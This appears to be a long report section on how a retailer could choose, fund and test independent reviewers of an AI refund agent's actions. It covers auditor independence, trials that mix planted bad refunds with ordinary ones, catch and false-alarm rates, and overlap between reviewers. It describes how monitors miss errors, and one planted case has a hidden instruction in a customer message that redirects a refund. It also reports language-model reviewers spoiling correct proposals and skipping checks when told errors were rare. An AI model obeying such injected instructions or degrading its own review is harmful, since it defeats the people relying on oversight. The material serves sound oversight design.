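Repeat checks would be the easiest to copy. If the specialists judge 300 refunds, someone with no connection to them or to the product team could judge a random 60 again without seeing the specialists' verdicts. This would take four hours at four minutes each. Refund records are easier to recheck than a chimney in one way, because they don't change between the two readings. But no instrument measures whether a refund was reasonable, and both readers may misunderstand the same courier's record.

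Random assignment needs several qualified candidates. The board's audit committee could approve four firms and draw one by lot each year, so that a lenient firm would have no better chance of being chosen than a strict one. AI companies would find this harder because there are few suitable assessors and their skills differ. A draw could send specialists in models' internal workings to investigate a cyberattack, so it would have to include only assessors who can answer the question being investigated.

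One company can't create a central pool alone. The retailer can move the fee from the product team's budget to the audit committee's, so that the people under review no longer control the money, though it still comes from the retailer. Several retailers could go further and pay into a fund run by someone else. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the inspection system now known as TÜV.

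Paying the specialists for accuracy makes sense only where a check has a clear answer, such as whether a refund went back to the card used for the order. On matters of judgement, it would reward them for guessing what the second reader will think.

The retailer has no equivalent of the regulator, so the audit committee would need the power to suspend the agent or lower its refund limit after a critical report.

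Even with all of this in place, the retailer shouldn't expect an 80% drop in errors. Many of the Gujarat auditors apparently knew how to take readings but made them up. An agent's reviewer may instead miss a bad action because the transcript is incomplete or the trick is new, and better incentives won't directly fix that. The experiment provides strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who hires and pays the auditor, but little evidence for any single remedy.

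### Accenture and Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the consulting company Accenture. The two formed a joint business group. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and Accenture was to give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

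Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, but this figure is not Accenture's fee.

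Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies this by citing the work's "importance and urgency" but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

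Pooled funding would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but Accenture would still earn money by helping companies use Claude. If Faculty found that Claude couldn't safely be given access to a company's systems, the finding could hurt Accenture's sales. This conflict exists even if Anthropic never pressures Faculty. Accenture could reduce it by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the consultants who sell Claude projects and by not tying the evaluators' pay to those sales.

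Anthropic's argument for Accenture is that the firm knows how companies use AI in practice. That is an advantage, like the customer-service manager's knowledge of refunds. Accenture also has many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could.

### The open letter and Anthropic's own criteria

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Its minimum conditions, as quoted by AFP, are that the companies that build the most advanced AI should not own or govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them" or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

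These conditions don't rule out an ordinary fee, so Anthropic's payment to Accenture doesn't in itself violate them. The joint business group is harder to reconcile with the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide also points out. The partnership involves training 30,000 people, which looks significant in the ordinary sense of the word.

Independence is also one of Anthropic's four conditions for assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes this as holding no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This dependence test can give a different result from the letter's. A large consulting firm that does a lot of other business with a client may still pass, because that client provides only a small part of its income. A nonprofit whose only income was an evaluation fee would fail the dependence test but could meet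 all three of the letter's conditions. The retailer should apply both tests, since a reviewer can be afraid of losing a client or eager to sell it something else.

Anthropic responded to the objection about the fee by agreeing that a different source of money would be better, but this doesn't address the objection about the joint business. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, which gives readers another reason to ask about Accenture's other ties.

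### Evaluators that use their own money

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and on public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, so Anthropic can't punish a critical report by withholding a fee. METR also has no consulting projects to protect.

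Critics still question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Friendships and shared views can influence a reviewer without any payment, though they're harder to measure than a contract. Nonprofits also have to consider what their donors want. Some help comes in kind, such as the $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation. A company can set few conditions on help it has already given, but an evaluator that expects to need more next year is in a weaker position.

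A company can influence a reviewer through access, much as it can through contract renewal. A nonprofit that studies advanced AI needs access inside the companies, and a company that dislikes its report can invite someone else next time. Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing a rule to stop people embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

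Reviewers' own funding is also limited. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem was money and that evaluators needed a viable business model. Donations might pay for six people at one company, but they're unlikely to pay for reviews at every AI company, let alone reviews of a retailer's refund agent.

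A pool could pay for more reviews if companies had to contribute whether or not they liked the findings. Someone other than the contributors would have to choose the evaluators, or the companies would have the same influence as a group. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a nonprofit that would oversee auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. This would provide something like Gujarat's repeat checks and threat of losing a licence.

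### Rules on outside auditors

The most prominent US commitment to external review is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remain open. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. A company can apparently fulfil the pledge with assessors it picks itself.

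Illinois' SB 315 deals with outside audits of AI developers. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Enrolment makes an auditor easier to trace but doesn't change who pays. Bills can change before they pass, so a company that either bill may cover should check the current text and whether it's in force.

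A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have experts outside the AI companies judge whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because it would create a market for independent verification. Whether such a market helps depends on who buys the reviews. Gujarat also had a market, and its auditors competed partly by selling cheap reports that nobody expected to be accurate.

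In mid-2026, the European Union was still working out its requirements for external evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission sought expert advice on how independent and how qualified these evaluators should be.

These measures concern audits of AI developers, their models or their safety practices, and none requires an outsider to approve an agent's individual actions. The retailer, which builds its agent on someone else's model, can borrow ideas from them but shouldn't assume that an audit of its model provider covers its agent's refunds.

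### How to check a reviewer's independence

The retailer can use the same procedure for its risk team, a contracted night shift or the two specialists. Someone who reports to the audit committee should carry it out, because if the product team did, it would be judging its own choice.

1. Write down the most unwelcome finding the reviewer could plausibly make, such as that the agent should stop paying refunds before Christmas. List the people who would lose something as a result.
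2. Find out whether anyone on that list appoints, pays, promotes or can dismiss the reviewer. For an outside firm, include whoever decides on renewal. For an employee, include bonuses and redundancy decisions, which remained a weak point for Boeing's internal certifiers even after a reorganisation.
3. Ask for other ties in writing. A firm should list its other contracts and bids, its shares, any free services and the share of its income that comes from the retailer. As a benchmark, the international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one client of public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. An employee should disclose any earlier work on the agent and any plan to join the product team.
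4. Compare the question the reviewer wanted to ask with the final one, and find out who changed it and why. For an internal team, check which records it may not open.
5. Look up the reviewer's last few unwelcome findings. Did anyone act on them, and does the reviewer still have the work? If there were none in two years, the agent may be very good, or the reviewer may have learned to keep quiet.
6. Have someone without these ties judge a random fifth of the cases again, and note which way the two disagree.
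7. For each tie, decide whether to cut it, disclose it next to the findings or give that question to another reviewer.

The direction of the disagreements in step 6 matters as much as their number. Suppose the second reader disagrees with the specialists on 12 of 60 refunds, and in 11 of these the specialists had been kinder to the agent. If mistakes were equally likely either way, a split at least that favourable to the agent would happen about 0.3% of the time:

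(12 + 1)/2¹² ≈ 0.003.

The specialists may be biased, or the second reader may be unusually strict, so a third person should look at the 12 cases. An even split would suggest carelessness or a vague policy, and changing who pays wouldn't help much with either.

At the retailer, the specialists would fail steps 2 and 4. The audit committee could take over their contract, pay a flat fee for a fixed term and bar them from selling the product team anything else for a year afterwards. It could also let them ask a broader question, such as how someone might get money they aren't owed from the agent. The risk team would probably fail step 2 if its head reports to the same executive as the head of customer service. Moving the whole team would be slow, but the audit committee could start by approving the analysts' bonuses and any dismissals.

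## Testing candidate reviewers with planted bad actions

A reviewer can be free of the product team's influence and still miss most bad refunds. The retailer can test how many each candidate misses by mixing harmless imitations of bad refunds with ordinary ones and giving every candidate the same cases. There doesn't seem to be a published trial that compares an application owner, an internal team and an outside party in this way, so the retailer would have to run its own.

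### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

For each group, the retailer calculates a catch rate (the share of planted bad actions that the group stops or reports) and a false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary actions that it stops). The retailer needs both rates to judge a group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that oversee other systems, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations.

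An approval rate alone is even less informative. Suppose a test contains 100 bad refunds and 400 ordinary ones. A perfect reviewer approves only the 400 ordinary refunds, or 80%. Someone who refuses every fifth case without reading it also approves 80%, but catches only about 20 of the bad refunds and refuses about 80 ordinary ones.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports both rates from an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Twenty volunteers used each of the four approval screens.

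| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, linked to show the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 |

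Reviewers whose screens showed more information caught more bad actions, but they also stopped slightly more harmless requests. The difference in catches between the last two screens could be due to chance. The catch rates for the first and last screens differ by about 31 percentage points, probably more than the retailer will find between two departments. If the risk team had a better screen than customer service during the trial, the retailer would mostly be comparing the screens rather than the teams.

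### Building the set of cases

Someone who won't take part in the trial and doesn't answer to the product team should prepare the cases. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs that the organisation already knows are bad, and replays of near misses. Whoever invents a case knows the right answer, but for an old case someone first has to work it out, with plenty of time and all the records. The retailer can then compare that answer with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

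The planted refunds might include:

- a claim for a lost parcel that the customer signed for
- a second payment for a parcel that somebody has already refunded
- a refund to a new card after a hidden instruction in the customer's message
- a small refund to an account that has already received nine others this month.

Each planted case should have a matching harmless version, or reviewers will soon learn to refuse every new card. For the third case, this could be a customer who added a card after proving her identity in a shop. Ghanem also recommends matched cases without a flaw. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a test set of 125 coding-agent actions, 12 of which look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded code that the agent can download again.

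The right answer is sometimes a matter of opinion. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers may agree more or less. The retailer should have two people label each case separately and leave out any they can't agree on. Otherwise, a reviewer could lose points merely for disagreeing with the test's author.

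Cases also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, but the success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Every group of reviewers therefore needs the same cases, because a group given easier ones would look much better than it was.

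Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the agent's own, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that testing with them can overstate how many errors a reviewer catches. The retailer can check for this as Ghanem proposes, by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by her miss rate on independently planted ones. If she misses 40% of planted errors but 60% of the real errors that a later audit finds, the ratio is 1.5, which means the trial overstated how well she detects the agent's errors.

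### Running the trial safely

Suppose five people from customer service and five from the risk team take part. The retailer prepares 500 cases, 100 planted and 400 ordinary. Each group judges all 500, with each person taking 100. At four minutes a case, this takes each person almost seven hours, which the retailer should spread over several shifts. A contracted firm could supply a third group.

Both groups get the same screen, records, written policy and time allowance. Reviewers can approve an action, refuse it or ask a question. The retailer records questions separately, so that a reviewer isn't credited with catching a bad action just by asking about every action. It also records how many minutes each reviewer spends on a case and, separately, how long she waits for answers.

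Giving both groups the same material can put customer service at a disadvantage, because much of what its staff know doesn't apply to invented customers and parcels. The retailer should therefore include some old cases in which the outcome depended on unwritten knowledge, such as the case of the coffee machine in the district where the courier's scanners had failed. Neither group should include anyone who handled those cases originally.

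The order of cases matters too, since a tired reviewer may miss whatever comes last. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every participant received 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and seven that went too far, in one of two orders. The study also set its rules for excluding participants' results before the experiment. The retailer should set its own exclusion rules in advance, or a manager who dislikes the result may find reasons to discard part of it.

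The safest place for the trial is a copy of the approval system that can't send money or messages. If the retailer later plants cases in the live queue, it needs some precautions:

1. Use invented customers and accounts, and never run a planted hidden instruction through the live agent.
2. Keep a list of planted cases that reviewers can't see. The payment system checks it and blocks the payment and any message to the customer, even if the reviewer approves them.
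3. Give the list to one person on each shift, who can step in before a planted case leads someone to suspend the agent or call the police.
4. Remove planted cases from the refund statistics afterwards.

Ghanem adds that the test set should stay secret and change regularly. Reviewers talk to each other, so the fourth analyst tested with the same cracked water tank will probably have heard about it.

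### Reviewers who know they are being tested

In an announced trial, reviewers know there is something to find. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first of two rounds, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain part of this increase, but participants also learned from the results that they had missed defects. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment also knew they were being evaluated.

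The number of bad cases is another clue. One in five is convenient for a trial but probably far above the rate in the retailer's real queue, where people who rarely see a bad case may start approving by habit. Software reviewers can also check less when they expect fewer errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, a language model reviewed drafts with an error rate of 30%. It looked something up in all 40 reviews when its instructions gave the true rate, but looked nothing up in 29 of 40 when they gave a rate of 3%.

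After the announced trial, the retailer can therefore plant a few cases in the ordinary queue over several months. It should tell reviewers that this will happen, but not when or how often. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) compares this with the testing of clinical laboratories, which receive samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. If the retailer plants one case in 100, it needs 10,000 reviews to collect 100 results. These results arrive more slowly but better reflect ordinary work, so if a group's catch rate drops from 70% in the trial to 40% in the queue, the retailer should plan with the lower figure.

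### Seventy catches against sixty

Suppose the announced trial produces these results:

| | Customer service | Risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad refunds caught | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Ordinary refunds stopped | 40 of 400 | 8 of 400 |
| Average minutes per case | 2.5 | 4 |

Customer service caught ten percentage points more. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.13,

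or from about −3 to +23 points. The results are compatible with customer service being much better, but also with the risk team being slightly better, so the test doesn't settle the matter.

To plan a larger trial, the retailer can use a standard formula for the number of planted actions each group needs:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356.

Here 0.65 is the average of the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 95% level, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. If the true rates are 70% and 60%, about four in five trials of this size would detect the difference. With four ordinary refunds for each planted one, each group must judge 1,780 cases, which takes about 119 hours at four minutes per case.

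Both calculations treat the groups' results as unrelated, but the groups judged the same cases. The retailer should therefore also count the planted refunds that each group caught and the other missed. If those counts were 28 for customer service and 18 for the risk team, the interval would stay the same. If they were 14 and 4, it would run from about 2 to 18 points and would favour customer service.

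The calculations also treat every decision as independent, although one careless reviewer can account for many misses. If a tenth of the variation in catches comes from differences between reviewers, and each person reviews 20 planted cases, a group's 100 decisions provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. This matters if the retailer wants to know how good customer service staff are in general, but less if it would employ exactly these five people.

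The totals can also hide what each group is good at:

| Planted cases | Customer service | Risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about refund policy | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Signs of fraud | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Customer service leads overall only because half the planted cases concerned policy. If four in five had concerned fraud, customer service would have caught 58% of the cases and the risk team 66%, at the same catch rates for each type. The retailer should choose the mix of cases before the trial, based on its own records of losses, and report the results for each type separately.

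The difference in false alarms is clearer. Customer service stopped 10% of ordinary refunds and the risk team stopped 2%, a difference of eight percentage points with an interval from about 5 to 11. Customer service may have caught more bad refunds only because it refused more refunds overall. Psychologists use a measure called *d′* to separate the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from the tendency to refuse. It converts the catch rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. *d′* is about 1.8 for customer service and 2.3 for the risk team, which suggests that the risk team is better at telling bad refunds from good ones, even though it caught fewer.

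### Overruling a correct decision

A false alarm does the most harm when the reviewer's decision is final. For example, if the agent correctly proposes a refund of 240 euros, the reviewer might replace it with a wrong decision by refusing the refund or cutting it to 24 euros.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how often language models acting as reviewers overrule correct proposals. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, small models that anyone can download. Each task offered seven options, and the correct choice was the best one within a fixed limit. The reviewer received a proposal that was correct, broke the limit, or stayed within it but wasn't the best. When the reviewer's recommendation was binding, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

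The form had always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewer to change the proposal even though it could recommend the original. Ali therefore ran another test with an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case, and neither model ever escalated.

| | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals over the limit that the reviewer brought within it | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
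| Correct proposals that the reviewer spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

A test that contained only bad proposals would have ranked Mistral far ahead, although it spoiled every correct decision it saw.

Ali also tried a stricter rule, under which the reviewer could change a proposal only if it correctly documented a breach of the limit and offered a replacement that complied. A program checked both conditions. The rule protected all the correct proposals but prevented useful changes to those that were merely second-best. In further tasks about public projects, the share of second-best proposals that ended as the best choice was 51 percentage points lower with Qwen and 87.5 points lower with Mistral than when the reviewer could change proposals freely.

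No people took part, and a program could work out the right answer to every task, so the figures don't show how often a risk analyst would spoil a good refund. They do show that a high catch rate can coexist with a great deal of damage. Suppose 100 of 10,000 real refund proposals are bad and the groups perform as they did in the trial:

| | Customer service | Risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds stopped | 70 | 60 |
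| Good refunds stopped | 990 | 198 |

Both groups would stop more legitimate refunds than bad ones. But wrongly stopping a refund usually does less harm than paying a fraudulent one, because the customer can complain and still get the money. If the retailer considers ten wrongful stops as bad as one bad refund, the risk team's review is worthwhile, because the 6 bad refunds it stops outweigh its 19.8 wrongful stops. Customer service would stop 7 bad refunds, equivalent to 70 wrongful stops, but would make 99 wrongful stops, so its review isn't worthwhile.

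The retailer could borrow Ali's stricter rule by letting an analyst refuse a refund only if she names the broken rule and the record that proves it. She would send other doubts to customer service as questions. This should reduce wrongful refusals, but a new kind of fraud may not break any written rule, so she would also need the power to hold a payment while someone investigates.

### Indicators between trials

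A trial shows how reviewers perform only at the time it is run. Two papers from 2026 propose indicators that the retailer could monitor afterwards, but neither reports an experiment on them. Other research has tested some of the ideas.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Age or length of the approval queue | Reid and colleagues; Ghanem | Proposal only |
| Time per decision | Reid and colleagues; Ghanem | Some support from coding and patent examination |
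| Override rate compared with the agent's known error rate | Ghanem | Proposal only |
| Unaided catch rate on planted errors | Ghanem | Researchers have measured catch rates in experiments, but not whether regular tests predict performance at work |

Time per decision has the most support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so careful checking can't explain the whole gap. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that must review large amounts of AI output, cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Neither result gives the retailer a safe minimum review time for refunds, but a drop from four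 minutes to one would be a good reason to test the team again.

Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had left a hidden defect in place. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The retailer needs to audit the agent's errors before it can use the override rate. If 2% of the refunds that reach the analyst are wrong, a perfect reviewer would refuse about 20 in 1,000. An analyst who refuses three must be missing most of them. One who refuses 20 may still be refusing the wrong 20, so an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that the analyst is catching the errors.

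To measure the unaided catch rate, the retailer has the analyst judge planted cases without seeing the agent's proposal or using AI help. If she catches 70% this way but only 50% on the normal screen, the agent's proposal is probably influencing her, and the retailer should show it only after she has recorded her own view.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the software and the people together, as the share of planted flaws that get past both. Suppose the retailer's rules flag 80 of 100 planted refunds and the risk team catches 48 of those. The team's catch rate is 60%, but 52 of the 100 refunds still get through. The paper also proposes timing three steps separately: action to flag, flag to review, and review to repair. A long delay could come from a rule that runs only at night rather than from the analysts.

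*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording when people discover each defect and how serious it is. For refunds, the retailer could record whether someone found the error before payment, in a later sample or through an outside complaint. If the team starts to miss more errors, it reports fewer, and a manager who sees only its reports may conclude that the agent has improved. Recording when errors are found would correct that impression, though this proposal is also untested.

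## Dividing the work among the three: a worked example

The retailer should choose a reviewer separately for each class of action, meaning a group of actions that raise the same questions. The customer-service manager, for example, can judge well whether a loyal customer deserves an exception, but not whether a card added yesterday is a sign of fraud. Refunds to the card that paid for the order are therefore one class, and refunds to a new card are another. They are separate even when the amounts are the same, because a thief would ask for the money to go to a new card.

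### A procedure for each class of action

Someone who doesn't answer to the product team should work through these steps:

1. Write down the worst plausible result of a bad action and whether the retailer could undo it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into those the agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying a person, and high-risk or irreversible ones that need approval.
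2. Decide how long the action can wait and what happens if nobody answers. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which for most refunds is to keep holding the money.
3. Name the fact that would expose a bad action and the people who would recognise it.
4. If the application owner gains from an approval, let her supply background and have someone else decide.
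5. Cross out anyone who may not see the records the decision needs, including anyone whose redacted copy would lack the important fact.
6. Choose the remaining candidate with the best results in tests with planted cases. Name a deputy and the person who can overrule the decision.
7. Add up the hours. If the reviewers don't have them, change the limits or hire people before the agent goes live.

Reviewers shouldn't order their cases by risk alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can still change the outcome, how much is at stake and how much effort the review takes. A suspicious refund sent to a closed account last week may be riskier than one still on hold, but an hour spent reviewing the held refund will probably save more. The evidence for this method is thin. The method nearly tied with ranking by risk on one measure, and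 its advantage on another depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors people can correct.

For the refund agent, the procedure might give this result:

| Class of action | Harm, and whether the retailer can undo it | How long it can wait | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to 200 euros to the original card | Small loss, often recoverable | Minutes | Software limits and the classifier; customer service takes the flags | Reading every case would cost more than most errors |
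| Larger refund to the original card | Larger loss, sometimes recoverable | About an hour | Customer service; contractors at night if the listed checks settle it | Knowledge of products and couriers |
| Refund outside the written policy | Moderate loss, and other customers may expect the same | A day | Customer-service manager; risk team just before her annual targets are due | She knows the unwritten exceptions |
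| Message that admits fault or promises money | Commits the company, no way to take it back | Hours | Customer-service manager | Judgement about customers |
| Refund to a new card | Theft, hard to recover | Until someone checks the customer's identity | Risk team, with background from customer service | Knowledge of fraud, no stake in closing the complaint |
| Repeated refunds to one account | Organised fraud, hard to recover | Payments stop until someone decides | Risk team, which can suspend the agent | View across applications |
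| Higher limit or wider permissions for the agent | Affects every later refund | Weeks | Risk team, after an outside test if the change is large | The product team proposes it and shouldn't approve it |
| Actions without a flag | Unknown, already done | Weeks | Outside assessors, from a random sample | They took no part in the original decisions |

Data sensitivity mainly affects the rows that involve outsiders. The contractors see only the cases they decide, and the assessors get labelled copies.

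### One day's refunds, in invented numbers

Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A classifier flags 400 actions, including 16 of the harmful ones. A person spends three minutes reviewing each flagged action, which takes 20 hours in total. If she catches half of the harmful actions she reviews, she stops 8. The other 12 go through because the classifier missed 4 and she wrongly approved 8.

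The 50% catch rate is a guess. A reviewer who caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 2 of the 16, while one who caught 75.8%, as the volunteers with the best approval screen did, would stop about 12.

The retailer could add a second reviewer with the same 50% catch rate, who reads every flag that the first one approved. If the first reviewer raises no false alarms, that leaves 392 flags, or 19.6 hours of reading. The benefit depends on how the two reviewers' misses are related:

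| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 12 |
| Two reviewers, unrelated misses | 12 | 8 |
| Two reviewers, identical misses | 8 | 12 |

Most pairs will fall somewhere between the last two rows. Let *r* be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The second reviewer then stops

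16 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 4 × (1 − *r*)

more harmful actions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives some measured values of *r* for software. Six AI systems looked for errors that the researchers had planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlation between any two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two that shared a prompt had a correlation of 0.48. At that value, the second refund reviewer would stop about 2 more harmful actions a day instead of 4. People may overlap more or less than these systems did.

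### When a different kind of reviewer adds more

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence about people. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 mammograms in the Netherlands, each read by two radiologists and two radiographers, the staff who take the images. A single radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers detected at screening or in the following two years. If the two radiologists' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have found about 87%, but the actual pairs found 68.6%. One radiologist and two radiographers together found 75.2%.

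The first radiologist had missed about 278 cancers. A second radiologist found 37 of these, or 13%, while the two radiographers found 87, or 31%. At these rates, another reviewer of the same kind would stop about one of the 8 harmful refunds the first reviewer approved, and two reviewers of a different kind would stop two or three.

Part of this difference comes from how the readings were arranged, not from the kind of reader. There were two radiographers but only one second radiologist, who could see the first radiologist's opinion. The calculation also assumes that the clinic refers every woman whose mammogram either group found suspicious. Referrals rose from 1.24% of women with one radiologist to 1.36% with a second radiologist and 1.96% with the radiographers. That is about nine extra referrals for each extra cancer with the radiographers and fewer than four with the second radiologist.

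In a laboratory study, adding a second person of the same kind helped much more. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched noisy images for a rare letter. People who worked alone found 39.8% of the letters. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9% between them, slightly more than the 64.9% expected if their misses were unrelated.

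The difference probably comes from why people missed things. Several participants found each letter, so those who missed it had mostly looked too quickly or in the wrong place, and a partner was likely to look somewhere else. Radiologists share training and habits, and some of the cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. A second reviewer of the same kind therefore helps catch slips. Someone with different knowledge or records is more useful when the first reviewer wouldn't have recognised the problem even with more time.

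*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that AI models reviewing a related model's code have nothing to compare the code with unless they have a separate specification. In the refund example, the equivalent is a second analyst who sees the same screen but not the courier's record.

Suppose the 16 flagged harmful actions consist of 8 policy mistakes and 8 frauds. A customer-service reviewer catches 7 of the policy mistakes and 1 fraud, while a risk analyst catches 1 policy mistake and 7 frauds. Both have a catch rate of 50%. This is a more extreme split than in the trial described earlier, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If misses are unrelated within each type, the customer-service reviewer's approved flags could go to:

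- another customer-service reviewer, who would stop 1.75 more on average
- a risk analyst, who would stop 6.25 more.

The retailer could avoid reading flags twice by sending the policy flags to customer service and the fraud flags to the risk team. Together they would stop 14 of the 16 in 20 hours, compared with 14.25 in almost 40 hours if both teams read the flags in turn. Splitting the flags works only if the retailer can tell from each one which kind of problem it may be, so the case should include the rule that raised the flag. Ambiguous flags could still go to both teams.

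#### A test before hiring a third reviewer

The retailer can measure how much its reviewers overlap by having two of them judge the same flags separately for a few months. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) studies AI agents that select items for a human expert, but its reasoning also applies to people. Suppose that on an average day both reviewers catch the same 4 harmful actions, and each catches another 4 that the other misses. A third reviewer of the same kind could add at most 4 a day.

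This is because any action that only the third reviewer would catch is one that the first would miss. If the three are interchangeable, such actions can't be more common than those that the second reviewer caught and the first missed, and there were 4 of those. For any number of reviewers, the limit is the number of harmful actions that exactly one of them caught, divided by the number of reviewers. The limit doesn't apply to a reviewer of a different kind, who may catch things that none of the others would.

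If the first two catch the same 8 and miss the same 8, the limit is zero. They also agree on all 400 flags, which a manager could mistake for proof that they are careful. Chang and Zhang show that agreement alone isn't enough to tell a correct consensus from a shared mistake.

### What an outside sample can find

A second reviewer does not help with the 4 harmful actions a day that are not flagged. Suppose an outside party reads a random 1% of the 19,600 unflagged actions, or 196 a day. At three minutes each, this takes 9.8 hours a day. The sample contains an average of 0.04 harmful actions a day, or one every 25 days, so the assessors spend 245 hours reading for each harmful action in their sample. The first reviewer spends 2.5 hours for each one she stops. If the assessors recognise half of the harmful actions they read, they would find one about every 50 days, after the payment has gone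 out.

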